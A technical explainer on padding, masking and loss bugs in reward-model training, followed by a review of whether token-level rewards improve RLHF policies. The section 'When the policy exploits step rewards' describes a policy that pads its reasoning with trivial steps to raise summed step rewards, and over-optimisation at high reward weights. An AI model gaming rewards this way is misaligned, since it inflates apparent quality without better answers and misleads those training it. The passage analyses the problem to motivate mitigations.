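A single RLHF project often uses both left and right padding. Most generation code continues each row from its last position, so prompts need padding on the left. Huang and colleagues pad on the right when they train the reward model, where each 638-token row holds a prompt and a response. For PPO, they pad the prompts on the left to 512 tokens, and the policy generates 53 more. They then replace everything after the first EOS token with padding, so a row can have padding at both ends. NVIDIA's *Padding in NeMo RL* documents a training library, NeMo RL, that uses only right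 padding, so one length per row is enough to locate all the real tokens.

### Three separate jobs

The attention mask controls which tokens the backbone can use when it computes a vector. In a left-to-right model, padding on the right comes after all the real tokens, so it can't affect their vectors even without the mask. Padding on the left comes before the real tokens, so only the mask stops it from affecting their vectors.

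Left padding can also shift the position numbers the model uses to place each token. The prompt in row B should start at position 0, although it sits in column 2. In May 2024, vwxyzjn, the GitHub account that also hosts Huang and colleagues' code, posted a test script that numbers each token by how many real tokens precede it. This gives the left-padded row the positions 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3.

The attention mask doesn't remove anything from the loss. The backbone still produces a vector at every padding position, and the score head turns it into a number like any other. A separate loss mask has to exclude those numbers. Programmers often write it into the labels, with −100 at every position that shouldn't count. If A is a correct answer and B a wrong one, the labels for an outcome reward model are:

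| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for A | −100 | −100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labels for right-padded B | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |

PyTorch, the software underneath most of this code, skips the label −100 by default in its ordinary cross-entropy loss, but not in the binary version that outcome models use. Lambert therefore selects the valid positions before computing the loss. Without that step, a position with score $z$ and label −100 would contribute

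$$\log(1 + e^{z}) + 100z,$$

which training can lower without limit by making $z$ more negative. A loss that falls far below zero is the symptom.

The third job is finding the last real token, whose score usually serves as the score for the whole response. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss uses only that score, so it needs the token's index but no loss mask. The table shows what other losses need, using right-padded B as the example.

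| Loss | Positions that count in B |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on the final score | 3 |
| Outcome label copied to every token | 2 and 3 |
| Labels on reasoning steps | The last token of each step |
| Pull of earlier scores towards the final one | 2, with the score at 3 as the target |
| Sum or average of token scores | 2 and 3, in the total and in the count |
| Next-token loss, or DPO | Tokens 2 and 3 as targets, predicted from 1 and 2 |

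The last row differs because a language model predicts the next token, so the vector at position 1 predicts the token at position 2. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* (2025) drops the first column of the mask and the last column of the predictions so that the two line up. With the unshifted mask, training on B would skip the first word of the response and teach the model to write padding after the EOS token. A reward model with an added language-modelling loss needs the shifted mask for that loss and the unshifted mask for its scores, because each score belongs to the token at its own position.

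The harm from including prompt tokens depends on the loss. In DPO, the prompt's log-ratios are the same for both responses and cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. They don't cancel if the log-ratios are averaged over texts of different lengths. In a next-token loss, unmasked prompt tokens train the model to write prompts, and long prompts can make up most of the loss.

### Finding the last real token

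The simplest rule for finding the position of the last real token is to count the real tokens and subtract one. Lambert uses it in textbook code, and so does the reward trainer of LlamaFactory (2025), a popular fine-tuning library. B has four real tokens, so the rule gives position 3. Under right padding, this is the EOS token. Under left padding, it is token 22, the end of the prompt, so the score of B would not depend on the response.

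The next table compares four rules. Its last column is for the row [0, 21, 22, 41, 2, 0, 0], which has padding at both ends, as in PPO.

| Rule | Right padding (EOS at 3) | Left padding (EOS at 5) | Both (EOS at 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of real tokens, minus 1 | 3 | 3, wrong | 3, wrong |
| Last column | 5, wrong | 5 | 6, wrong |
| First padding token, minus 1 | 3 | −1, which works by luck | −1, wrong |
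| Rightmost token that isn't padding | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The third rule gives −1 whenever a row starts with padding. In Python, index −1 means the last position, which is correct when all the padding is on the left. Huang and colleagues describe using this rule. vwxyzjn's script makes it safe for PPO by searching for padding only after the prompt.

In the OPT models, an older family from Meta, each text begins with a token that has the same ID as padding, so a search for padding must skip the first match. DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's RLHF software, has a setting for this.

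The rightmost-token rule works in every column. The program multiplies each position number by 1 for a real token and 0 for padding, then takes the position of the largest result. For left-padded B, the products are 0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, so it picks position 5. *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, 2025) brought this rule to the Transformers classes that most developers use for reward models, first for Gemma and then for the other model families.

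It missed BioGPT, a model for biomedical text, whose classifier kept counting real tokens for more than a year. Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`* corrected this in June 2026 and described the old results under left padding as "silently wrong logits and loss". Anyone who used left padding with an affected version should recompute the scores.

The current shared code in Hugging Face's Transformers library (2025) still has two gaps in how it handles padding. If a program passes in vectors instead of token IDs, the code can't detect padding, so it uses the score at the last position and prints a warning. If the model has no padding token, the code rejects any batch of more than one text.

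### When padding and EOS share a number

Some language models have no padding token. According to Hugging Face, the original Llama 2 marks padding with −1, which isn't a usable vocabulary entry. Many developers therefore reuse the EOS token as padding. Right-padded B then becomes 21, 22, 41, 2, 2, 2, and you can no longer tell from the token numbers where the text ends and the padding starts.

The Transformers rule compares token numbers and ignores the attention mask. The rightmost token it counts as non-padding is now 41, so it skips the true EOS token and reads the score one position early. A user who asked about this in the Hugging Face forum thread *When training Llama for sequence classification* noted that this amounts to leaving out the EOS token.

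This may do little harm if the developer trains and uses the model in the same way, because the vector at position 41 already reflects the whole text. But a left-to-right model computes that vector before it reaches the EOS token, so the score can't distinguish a finished response from one cut off at the same word.

The harm is greater when a model was trained to score at the EOS token and a later program reads the score at the position before it, because ordinary training barely constrains the score there.

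Using the same token ID for padding and EOS also damages the next-token loss. If the program masks every token with the padding ID, it masks the true EOS token too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues warn that such a model often keeps writing summary text endlessly, so they use a dedicated padding token. The same applies to a reward model with an added language-modelling loss, but the damage is harder to notice because nobody reads the text it would write.

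There are other ways out. In zen-E, in *OPT-350m reward model by DeepSpeed-Chat*, the model pads with the EOS token but each example text has a separate end marker before it, so the score comes from the end of that marker. A more general solution is to take the mask from the tokeniser, which knows how long each text was before padding. With attention mask $m$, the index is

$$i = \max\{t : m_t = 1\},$$

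and this finds the EOS token on either side and with any choice of padding number. It fails only if the program has built the mask itself by comparing token numbers. Transformers went this way in another part of its code in 2026. Its text generator had been warning users of Qwen3 and other models about right padding that wasn't there, and Hugging Face's *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* made it consult the attention mask when one is available.

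### Texts that lose their ending

Models and training programs have a maximum input length. Cutting a longer text on the right removes its EOS token, so the score comes from the last remaining token instead.

Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how a user of the benchmark's software found that a reward model's accuracy on one dataset depended on the batch size. Accuracy was 42.9% with one text at a time, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three. While looking for the cause, the maintainers printed a batch of five texts prepared for a different reward model. Two of the five ended in an ordinary token because the tokeniser had truncated them and hadn't put the EOS token back, although it was configured to add one.

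The maintainers turned off truncation and moved the padding to the left. With those changes and the correct prompt format, the first model's accuracy stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% at batch sizes from 1 to 20. Truncation wasn't the only source of error, and Interconnects expects most accuracy figures of this kind to still have 1% to 3% error.

Turning truncation off only helps when the text fits in the model's context window. For longer texts, a program can cut the text one token short of the limit and add the EOS token, but this makes an unfinished response look finished. Some training libraries drop every pair in which either response is too long, which biases the data towards short responses. Huang and colleagues instead shorten the prompt by removing the last paragraph of the Reddit post. In their example, this reduces the prompt from 519 tokens to 449, leaving whole sentences and the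 cue for a summary at the end.

During PPO, the policy may reach the length limit without producing an EOS token. The reward model never learned how to score such text, so Huang and colleagues replace its score with a fixed −1. They inferred that Stiennon and colleagues had done the same, because the summaries from that earlier project always ended within the limit. The fixed score also encourages the policy to be brief.

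Whether −1 is a penalty depends on the other scores. One finished summary from a starting model in the same work scored −3.42, so a policy that wrote such summaries would have scored higher by never stopping. A developer who uses this method should first check the range of scores and choose a value near the bottom of it.

### Dividing by the wrong number

Masks also determine which positions are included in an average. In the earlier length-bias example, the token scores of the two responses total 3.2 and 3.6 but average 0.8 and 0.6. If the program pads both rows to a width of 8, sets the padding scores to zero and then takes the mean of each row, it divides both totals by 8 and gets 0.40 and 0.45, which reverses the ranking.

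Applying the mask to the sum of the token scores but not to the token count is a mistake, because it makes a response's score depend on the other texts in its batch. A longer text adds padding to the other rows, which raises their counts and shrinks their averages. Without any mask, the averages would also include the score head's outputs on padding.

Averaging a loss over a batch involves another choice. Suppose one response has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 0.2. Averaging over all tokens gives

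$$\frac{10 \times 1.0 + 90 \times 0.2}{100} = 0.28,$$

while averaging over responses gives $(1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60$. Both are legitimate objectives. The first gives the long response nine times the weight of the short one. The second weights the responses equally, so each token of the short response counts nine times as much as a token of the long one.

It is an error for the program to switch from averaging over tokens to averaging over responses without the developer noticing. If two processors each hold one response and average over its tokens before the results are combined, the result is 0.60, the average over responses, even though the developer asked for an average over tokens. The loss then changes with the number of processors. NVIDIA's code avoids this by counting the valid tokens in the whole batch first and having every processor divide by that number. It also has a second mask,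 with one entry per response, that removes invalid examples entirely.

Many programs sum the token losses and don't divide at all. For a response with $n$ tokens that count,

$$\lambda \sum_t m_t \ell_t = (\lambda n) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_t m_t \ell_t,$$

so a weight of $\lambda$ on the sum acts like a weight of $\lambda n$ on the average. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the effective weight is 0.5 for a response of 50 tokens and 5 for one of 500. The token term can therefore be a minor addition for one pair in a batch and drown out the preference loss for another.

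A published weight for a summed loss can be converted to one for an averaged loss by multiplying it by the typical response length in the original data. For example, TCRM's weight of 0.01 on its summed lookahead term corresponds to about 4 on an average over 400 tokens. The conversion is approximate because summing gives longer responses more weight, which no single weight on the average can reproduce. NVIDIA's DPO code can sum or average the preference loss and the added supervised loss independently, and sums both by default.

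### DeepSpeed-Chat's pairwise loss

DeepSpeed-Chat shows how a small choice of range can let padding into a loss. *DeepSpeed-Chat RLHF 阶段代码解读(1)*, a Chinese walkthrough of the software, reprints the source code of its reward model. The loss doesn't use only the final scores. It compares the two responses position by position, starting at the first token where they differ:

$$L = -\frac{1}{e - d}\sum_{t=d}^{e-1} \log \sigma\big(r^{c}_t - r^{r}_t\big).$$

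Here $r^c_t$ and $r^r_t$ are the scores at position $t$ of the chosen and the rejected text, $d$ is the first position where the texts differ, and $e$ is the end of the range. This resembles the loss that Rashid and colleagues apply at every length. Starting at $d$ makes sense because the shared prompt gets identical scores in both rows and would add nothing to the gradient.

According to a comment in the code, the loss covers only the differing tokens "before padding". But the program sets $e$ to the end of the longer response, so padding after the shorter one does enter. If A is the chosen response and B the rejected one, the loss makes four comparisons:

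| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 31 | 32 | 33 | EOS |
| B (rejected) | 41 | EOS | padding | padding |

Half of the comparisons involve padding. The vector at a padding position can draw on all the real tokens before it, so its score may act as a second evaluation of the finished response, and these comparisons aren't pure noise. The program compares A's EOS score with a padding score and B's with the score of the word 32. It compares the two EOS scores with each other only when the responses are equally long, even though these are the scores that it reports and that developers use to rank responses.

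The walkthrough's test run shows that a text can score higher on average across positions and still have the lower final score. With an untrained score head, the loss was 0.40, well below the 0.693 that equal scores would give, so the chosen text was ahead on average. But its final score was 0.004, below the rejected text's 0.262. A Bradley-Terry loss on those two final scores would have been 0.83.

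The code also contains a disabled alternative that uses only the last position of the range. *DeepSpeed-Chat RLHF 阶段代码解读(1)* describes both versions as acceptable, but the alternative takes the shorter response's score from a padding token. To compare final scores properly, the program has to use the score at each response's own last token. LlamaFactory does this now, although an earlier version used the same per-position loss as DeepSpeed-Chat.

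A developer who wants to keep the comparisons at every position could stop them at the end of the shorter response and add one term for the two final scores. It is unclear how much the padding reduces accuracy, but the effect presumably depends on how much the lengths differ within pairs. The loss also assumes right padding. If B were padded on the left, the rows would differ from the first position, and a check in the code would stop the program.

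### Tests worth running

The most useful test is to score a text alone and then in a batch with a much longer one, once with padding on the left and once with padding on the right. The scores should agree up to rounding. With their largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues found an average difference of about −0.0005 between left-padded and right-padded prompts, which is tiny compared with the typical variation in scores of about 2 points. But differences of opposite sign cancel in an average, so it's better to look at the largest difference for any single text. The script from vwxyzjn prints the scores of individual texts under both arrangements and with a smaller batch.

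A mismatch can come from reduced numerical precision as well as from a wrong mask. In *batched predictions with padding through the model don't seem to work correctly*, karthikramen got different scores from padded batches and at first suspected the mask, then the tokeniser. The cause turned out to be compressing the model's weights to 8-bit integers. Running the test at full 32-bit precision first helps separate a mask error from a precision effect.

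Filling a batch with copies of one text also helps, because no row needs padding and any difference between the scores has another source. When Interconnects tried this with a reward model built on DeBERTa, an older type of backbone, five copies scored between −1.98 and −2.74. Another model scored all five copies −1.1133.

Some mistakes are easier to find by looking at the tokens. Printing the token at the index where the program reads each score should show the EOS token in every row, including rows long enough to be truncated. Counting the EOS tokens also helps, because Interconnects found that forcing the tokeniser to add one sometimes produces two. For a next-token loss, the number of EOS tokens among the unmasked targets should equal the number of complete responses. If it is zero, the padding mask has masked them out. NeMo RL has a function that checks whether all padding follows the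 real tokens and starts at the position given by the recorded length.

The clearest way to test the loss itself is to check its gradient. After one backward pass, the gradient with respect to the score should be exactly zero at every padding position and at any prompt position the loss is meant to ignore. DeepSpeed-Chat's loss fails this test whenever the responses differ in length. Adding ten more columns of padding or splitting the batch across two processors should also leave the loss unchanged. The responses of 10 and 90 tokens are a good example for checking the split, because 0.28 and 0.60 are too far apart to mistake for rounding.

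## Do token-level rewards train a better language model than one final score?

Token-level rewards often help a policy learn more from each update, but it is much less clear that they produce a better policy for the same amount of computation. That depends largely on how much computation the rewards require and how well the training algorithm already assigns credit to individual tokens without them.

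### How PPO divides one score among the tokens

A reward model gives a response one score, but PPO has to decide for every token whether to make it more or less likely. It does this with its value model. Write $V_t$ for the value model's prediction, after token $t$, of the total reward still to come, and $r_t$ for the reward at the token. Apart from the penalty for drifting from the starting model, $r_t$ is zero until the last token, which receives the whole score. As Shen and colleagues derive it, the credit for a token is its advantage $A_t$:

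$$\delta_t = r_t + V_t - V_{t-1}, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The term $\delta_t$ measures how much the expected total reward changed when the policy generated the token. The advantage also includes later changes, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ per token.

The lamp example shows what $\lambda$ does. We treat each of the three steps as a single action, ignore the drift penalty, and assume the chance of a correct answer was 0.85 before the first step.

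| Step | Value before | Value after | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.80 | −0.85 |
| "12 + 5 = 18" | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| "The total is 18" | 0.05 | finished, reward 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With $\lambda = 0$, nearly all the blame falls on the wrong step, but only because the value model is accurate here. With $\lambda = 1$, each step gets the final reward minus the value before it. That estimate is right on average even if the value model is poor, but it is noisy. In this response, it penalises the correct first step. In a real response, many tokens separate an early step from a later mistake, and at the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 50 places before the mistake gets only $0.95^{50}$, or 8%, of the blame.

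PPO then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. It reuses each batch of responses for several updates, and stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in the favoured direction.

PPO already assigns credit to each token, even with a single score at the end. A dense reward gives some of the reward earlier, so the value model doesn't have to predict as far ahead. This matters because the value model is the weak part of the system. According to Shen and colleagues, it needs to be about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles memory and computation, and it becomes unstable when the only reward is a right-or-wrong verdict at the end.

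### GRPO gives every token the same credit

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Every token in the response gets this number. If two of eight answers to the lamp question are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each token of a correct answer gets +1.73, and each token of a wrong one gets −0.58, including the tokens of "3 × 4 = 12". If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

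GRPO's uniform credit is cruder than PPO's, but the errors mostly average out. A sound first step gets negative credit in a wrong answer, but it also appears in correct answers, where it gets positive credit. Over many samples, its average credit reflects how often answers that contain it succeed. Uniform credit therefore mainly adds noise, and a dense reward in GRPO should help by letting the policy learn the same thing from fewer samples.

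The simplest way to add such a reward is to give token $t$ the credit $A_i + w_t$, where $w_t$ is positive for tokens that made success more likely and negative for those that made it less likely. *Grad2Reward* (2026) instead computes a reward for every token from gradients, adds up the rewards from each token to the end of the response, and compares these sums within the group. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), a program that checks the final answer determines whether each token becomes more or less likely, and a teacher model with extra information determines by how much. The teacher's mistakes can therefore misplace credit within a response, but they can't reverse the direction of a token's update.

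### Which token rewards leave the goal unchanged

Adding rewards can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell found in 1999 that potential-based shaping, which rewards each token with the change it causes in a number $\Phi$, never does. The bare prompt can have any $\Phi$, or potential, as long as every finished response has a potential of zero. For a response of three tokens, the added rewards are

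$$(\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + (\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + (\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \Phi_3 - \Phi_0 = -\Phi_0.$$

The intermediate terms cancel (they telescope), leaving only the potential of the prompt alone. That potential is the same for every response to the prompt, so it doesn't change which response is best.

Suppose a policy has to complete "Water boils at" with "100 degrees" or "90 degrees", followed by the EOS token. The first gets a final score of 1 and the second gets 0. Let the potential be 0.6 for the prompt, 0.9 after "100", 1 after "100 degrees", 0.1 after "90" and 0 after "90 degrees".

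| Response | First token | "degrees" | EOS, with final score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "100 degrees" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "90 degrees" | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.6 |

Both totals are 0.6 below the original scores, and the gap between them is still 1. Now suppose the potential is badly wrong, with 0.1 after "100" and 0.9 after "90". The correct response receives −0.5, 0.9 and 0, for a total of 0.4, and the wrong one receives 0.3, −0.9 and 0, for a total of −0.6. These are the same totals as before, because the later rewards exactly offset the errors in the misleading early ones.

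Other token rewards don't have this guarantee. If a token classifier gives "90" a reward of 1.2 because the number often appears in good answers, the wrong response totals 1.2 and the correct one totals 1, so the policy that maximizes total reward writes "90".

The guarantee also limits how much shaping can help PPO. With an added potential, an accurate value model would learn to predict $V - \Phi$, and the change in outlook at each token would be

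$$r_t + \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1} + (V_t - \Phi_t) - (V_{t-1} - \Phi_{t-1}) = r_t + V_t - V_{t-1},$$

exactly what it was before. Shaping can therefore help PPO only to the extent that its value model is inaccurate, which is usually the case early in training. GRPO has more to gain because it has no value model, but also more to lose. If it credits each token only with that token's own shaped reward, the later correction never reaches the first token. In the example with the wrong potential, "90" would keep its +0.3 and "100" its −0.5. To be safe, the algorithm has to credit each token with all the rewards from that point on.

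### Splitting a finished score with attention

Some methods keep the ordinary reward model and divide its score among the tokens afterwards. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the reward model's attention weights, which show how strongly the vector at the last token draws on each earlier token. They took the weights from the last layer, averaged them, and rescaled them to add up to 1 over the response. The reward for token $t$ is its weight $\alpha_t$ times the score, mixed with the ordinary final reward:

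$$r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t R + (1-\beta)\,R\,\mathbf{1}[t = T].$$

Here $\beta$ sets the mix and $T$ is the last token. With $\beta = 1$, a score of 2 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three tokens receive rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The method needs almost no extra computation, because the reward model already computes the weights.

The table gives the average reward during PPO training. "Uniform" means every token gets an equal share of the score.

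| Task | Attention-based | Uniform | Final score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

On film reviews, the attention-based policy needed fewer than half as many steps to match the best reward of the policy trained on a single final score. On dialogue, splitting the reward equally among tokens gave 0.66 points of the 0.77-point improvement. An equal split contains no information about which tokens mattered, so the benefit there came mainly from receiving reward throughout the response. Length seems to be the reason. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be 140 to 160 tokens long, many runs with a single final score failed, while all the methods that spread the reward stayed stable. They did not search widely for settings that might have prevented these failures. In a separate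 comparison on dialogue, an automatic judge preferred the attention-based policy's answers to those of the single-score policy 69% of the time, but the comparison didn't include the equal-split policy.

Chan and colleagues present their method as a case of potential-based shaping, with the score times the attention so far as the potential. The theorem requires a potential that depends only on the text so far, but theirs depends on the finished response, so the guarantee doesn't hold. Suppose the last token can be X, which leads to a score of 2 and gets 10% of the attention, or Y, which leads to a score of 1 and gets 50%. With $\beta = 1$, X earns 0.2 at that point and Y earns 0.5. PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onwards, so it favours Y, although X gives the better response. The experiments show no sign of harm from this, and rewards on the film-review task rose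 steadily as $\beta$ increased.

A second weakness is that attention weights are never negative. If a response scores well overall, a false word in it gets a positive reward, which grows with the attention on that word. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention a heuristic proxy for importance. It instead uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to reward each piece of text according to how much it adds to the score.

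### Sentences first, tokens second

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that the score for a whole response is too noisy to divide precisely among tokens. Their method first divides the score among sentences. It replaces each sentence with several variants, records how the score changes, and uses a bargaining formula to turn the changes into positive shares that add up to the full score. A small network, trained alongside the policy, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In the PPO code, the token shares only scale the response's ordinary advantage within fixed limits, which prevents extreme differences in credit between tokens.

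The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged the method's responses better and worse than those of three other policies, for two starting models. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Starting model | Against final score only | Against attention-based credit | Against *SCAR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 / 28.4 | 50.9 / 31.8 | 45.6 / 35.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.8 / 29.8 | 50.9 / 31.5 | 46.3 / 35.6 |

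The lead is smaller with a 9-billion-parameter policy and a reward model as the judge. On all five test datasets, that policy beat the one trained on a final score. It lost to attention-based credit on two of the datasets and to *SCAR* on one.

The evidence for the stability claim is weaker. In the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed by an average of 0.0010 per step, compared with 0.0113 for ordinary PPO, but the reported spreads, 0.013 and 0.034, are larger than the averages. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to about a third. In one run at more than three times the normal learning rate, the rewards of the attention-based and *SCAR* policies fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while those of the sentence-first policy did not. A single run doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

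The bargaining formula itself contributes little. The 9-billion-parameter policy won 53.3% of comparisons with ordinary PPO when the formula set each sentence's share, and 51.4% when every sentence got an equal share. The method also has to score many altered versions of each response. Chen and colleagues say it suits open-ended text better than proofs or code, where one wrong step can invalidate everything else.

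### What the extra signal costs

None of these comparisons holds computation fixed, and some token rewards need a lot of it. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same budget. They did 1,668 training runs on six small models, and wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each set.

For the main dense reward, the program cuts each maths solution at five fixed positions and samples four continuations from each cut. It estimates the value at each cut as the share of continuations that succeed, as *Math-Shepherd* does, and then discards the continuations. Each segment's credit is the change in value from its start to its end.

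Computing the dense reward takes 20 continuations per solution, and each continuation averages about half the length of a full solution. The continuations therefore add about ten solutions' worth of text for every solution the policy trains on. That is 91% of all generated tokens, the share Singh and colleagues report. Within a limit of 12.25 million tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model received 50 updates with the dense reward and 584 with ordinary GRPO.

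The dense reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points less accurate after the same number of tokens. In a repeat with twelve new random seeds, the latter gap was 14.9 points. The result is less extreme when the methods are compared at equal training time, because generating text in large batches takes less time per token than training on it. The table shows the difference in accuracy from ordinary GRPO. In the last two rows, a simple predictor of success based on the policy's hidden vectors replaces the sampled continuations.

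| Source of the token-level credit | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Predictor, credit from changes in value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Predictor, value subtracted from the final reward | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The predictor generates no extra text, but fitting it increased training time by almost a quarter, enough to cancel its small lead. By comparison, choosing training problems that the policy had about a 50% chance of solving raised the same model's accuracy by 0.8 points with the same number of tokens.

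### How far the cost result reaches

The direction of the result is well supported for this kind of reward. With four continuations per cut, the dense reward also trailed by 8 to 10 points at equal tokens on Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, though with only three seeds each. In a separate series of 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, no version of the dense reward beat the average gain from ordinary GRPO.

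The size of the gap is much less general. The 14.3 points come from runs that limited solutions to 380 tokens, and 73% of the model's first attempts hit that limit. The policy therefore had to learn, in part, to finish within the limit, which favors a method that makes many updates quickly. With a limit of 768 tokens, the gap at equal tokens was 6.6 points. When Singh and colleagues also let the dense-reward runs continue until they matched ordinary GRPO's training time, the gap fell to 3.3 points with four continuations per cut and 1.1 with one. The 1.1-point gap could be due to chance.

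The training budgets were also short. Ordinary GRPO was still early in training, when 500 extra updates help a lot. Once a policy has stopped improving, extra updates help little, and a better signal could matter more. The experiments don't cover that stage, or solutions tens of thousands of tokens long, where one final score covers far more decisions.

Most importantly, the 91% applies to values estimated by fresh sampling. A trained reward model that scores every token in one pass requires no additional generated text. Nikulkov's TCRM works this way, though the policy trained on its rewards with PPO was no better than one trained with an ordinary reward model. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a separately trained implicit reward model might have a different tradeoff between overhead and benefit.

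### Results in favour of token rewards

Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO (2025) uses nearly the same sampled values but produced the opposite result. Singh and colleagues summarise it as matching PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time and beating GRPO. VinePPO samples nine continuations at every reasoning step, which takes even more compute per solution, but it started from models already fine-tuned on the task and took several updates from each batch. Singh and colleagues' adaptation of VinePPO trailed ordinary GRPO by 1.1 points at equal time, but this was not a failed replication because they copied only how VinePPO computes credit, not its full training setup.

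PRIME (Cui and colleagues, *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*) avoids sampling altogether. Like ImplicitPRM, it uses log-ratios as token rewards, but it keeps training the reward model on the correctness of the policy's latest answers so that the rewards can keep up as the policy changes. Singh and colleagues list PRIME among the methods with reported gains. They also found that, beyond what reweighting whole solutions could achieve, the update from a PRIME-style log-ratio had no measurable alignment with the direction that would improve accuracy. But they used the log-ratio as a control, and the result doesn't show how PRIME's separately trained reward model would perform.

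Token rewards have also helped outside maths. Yin and colleagues trained better chat policies with segment rewards than with a single final score, and Wu and colleagues reduced toxicity more when they rewarded each sentence instead of only the full response. Neither experiment gave the methods it compared equal resources.

Other results come from distillation, in which a second model supplies the token-level signal. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen and colleagues took the token rewards from a copy of the policy trained with many updates on one batch. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on five sets of competition problems rose from 68.5% to 73.3%. But the copy, which learned from a loss on whole solutions, had already reached 72.9%. For a different starting model, the scores were 72.5% before training, 76.7% for the copy and 77.7% after distillation. Most of the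 gain therefore came from making many updates on the same data, and the token rewards added 0.4 points in the first case and 1.0 in the second.

Token rewards may matter more when developers repeat the process, because these rewards keep the policy closer to its starting point. With distillation, the Qwen3 model's average on three sets of problems rose to 73.6% after two batches and 76.4% after three. Without distillation, the average was 74.0% after two batches, barely higher than after one. The comparison ends there because there is no figure for a third batch without distillation. One of the three sets was also used to choose between versions of the model.

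Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher with rewards for final answers, then had a 1.7-billion-parameter model learn from the teacher's token probabilities. The small model did better this way than when they trained it directly with GRPO. They recommend using final-answer rewards on the model most able to discover good solutions, and token-level supervision to pass those solutions on. This is good advice when correctly labelled problems are scarce, which is the case they study. But the teacher has knowledge that the small model lacks, so the result isn't evidence that dividing a final score among tokens helps.

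A reward described as "dense" can be a graded score for the whole response. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) combines such a score, from a reward model, with a right-or-wrong check, and the resulting policies beat those trained on either signal alone. The score distinguishes between two correct answers, but it doesn't indicate which tokens made one of them better.

### When the policy exploits step rewards

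A policy can raise a sum of step rewards without improving its answers. Suppose a process reward model gives each sound step 0.9 and each wrong step 0.1. A correct three-step solution earns 2.7, while a solution with five sound but trivial steps and one fatal error earns 4.6. A policy that maximises the sum learns to pad its reasoning, because the reward from extra steps outweighs the reward lost to the error.

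Rewarding changes in value removes the incentive to pad, because a step that leaves the value unchanged gets no reward. Another method, PURE (2025), credits each step with the lowest of the step rewards still to come instead of their sum. In the example, this would make the padded solution worth 0.1 and the short one 0.9.

Even a reward that points in the right direction can harm training if its weight is too high. In a separate study with a higher learning rate, Singh and colleagues added the sampled reward to GRPO's ordinary credit at different weights. At low weights, the policy was about as accurate as with ordinary GRPO. At a high weight, it ended 12.4 points lower, and its accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training. The update still closely matched the direction of a fresh estimate, so the drop does not seem to be explained by the reward becoming misleading as the policy changed.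 But the policy drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point as with low weights, and its choice of words became much more random. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimising the reward. Checking a token reward for accuracy is therefore not enough to choose its weight.

### Does theory favour step labels?

It seems obvious that labels on steps should teach more than one label on the outcome. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions the advantage is limited. They consider a fixed set of $n$ responses, each with $H$ steps and only a total reward. A learner looks for step rewards whose sums fit the totals as closely as possible. For any policy $\pi$, the gap between its true expected reward $J(\pi)$ and the expected reward $\hat{J}(\pi)$ under the learned step rewards is then, with probability at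 least $1 - \epsilon$, at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\epsilon)}{n}}.$$

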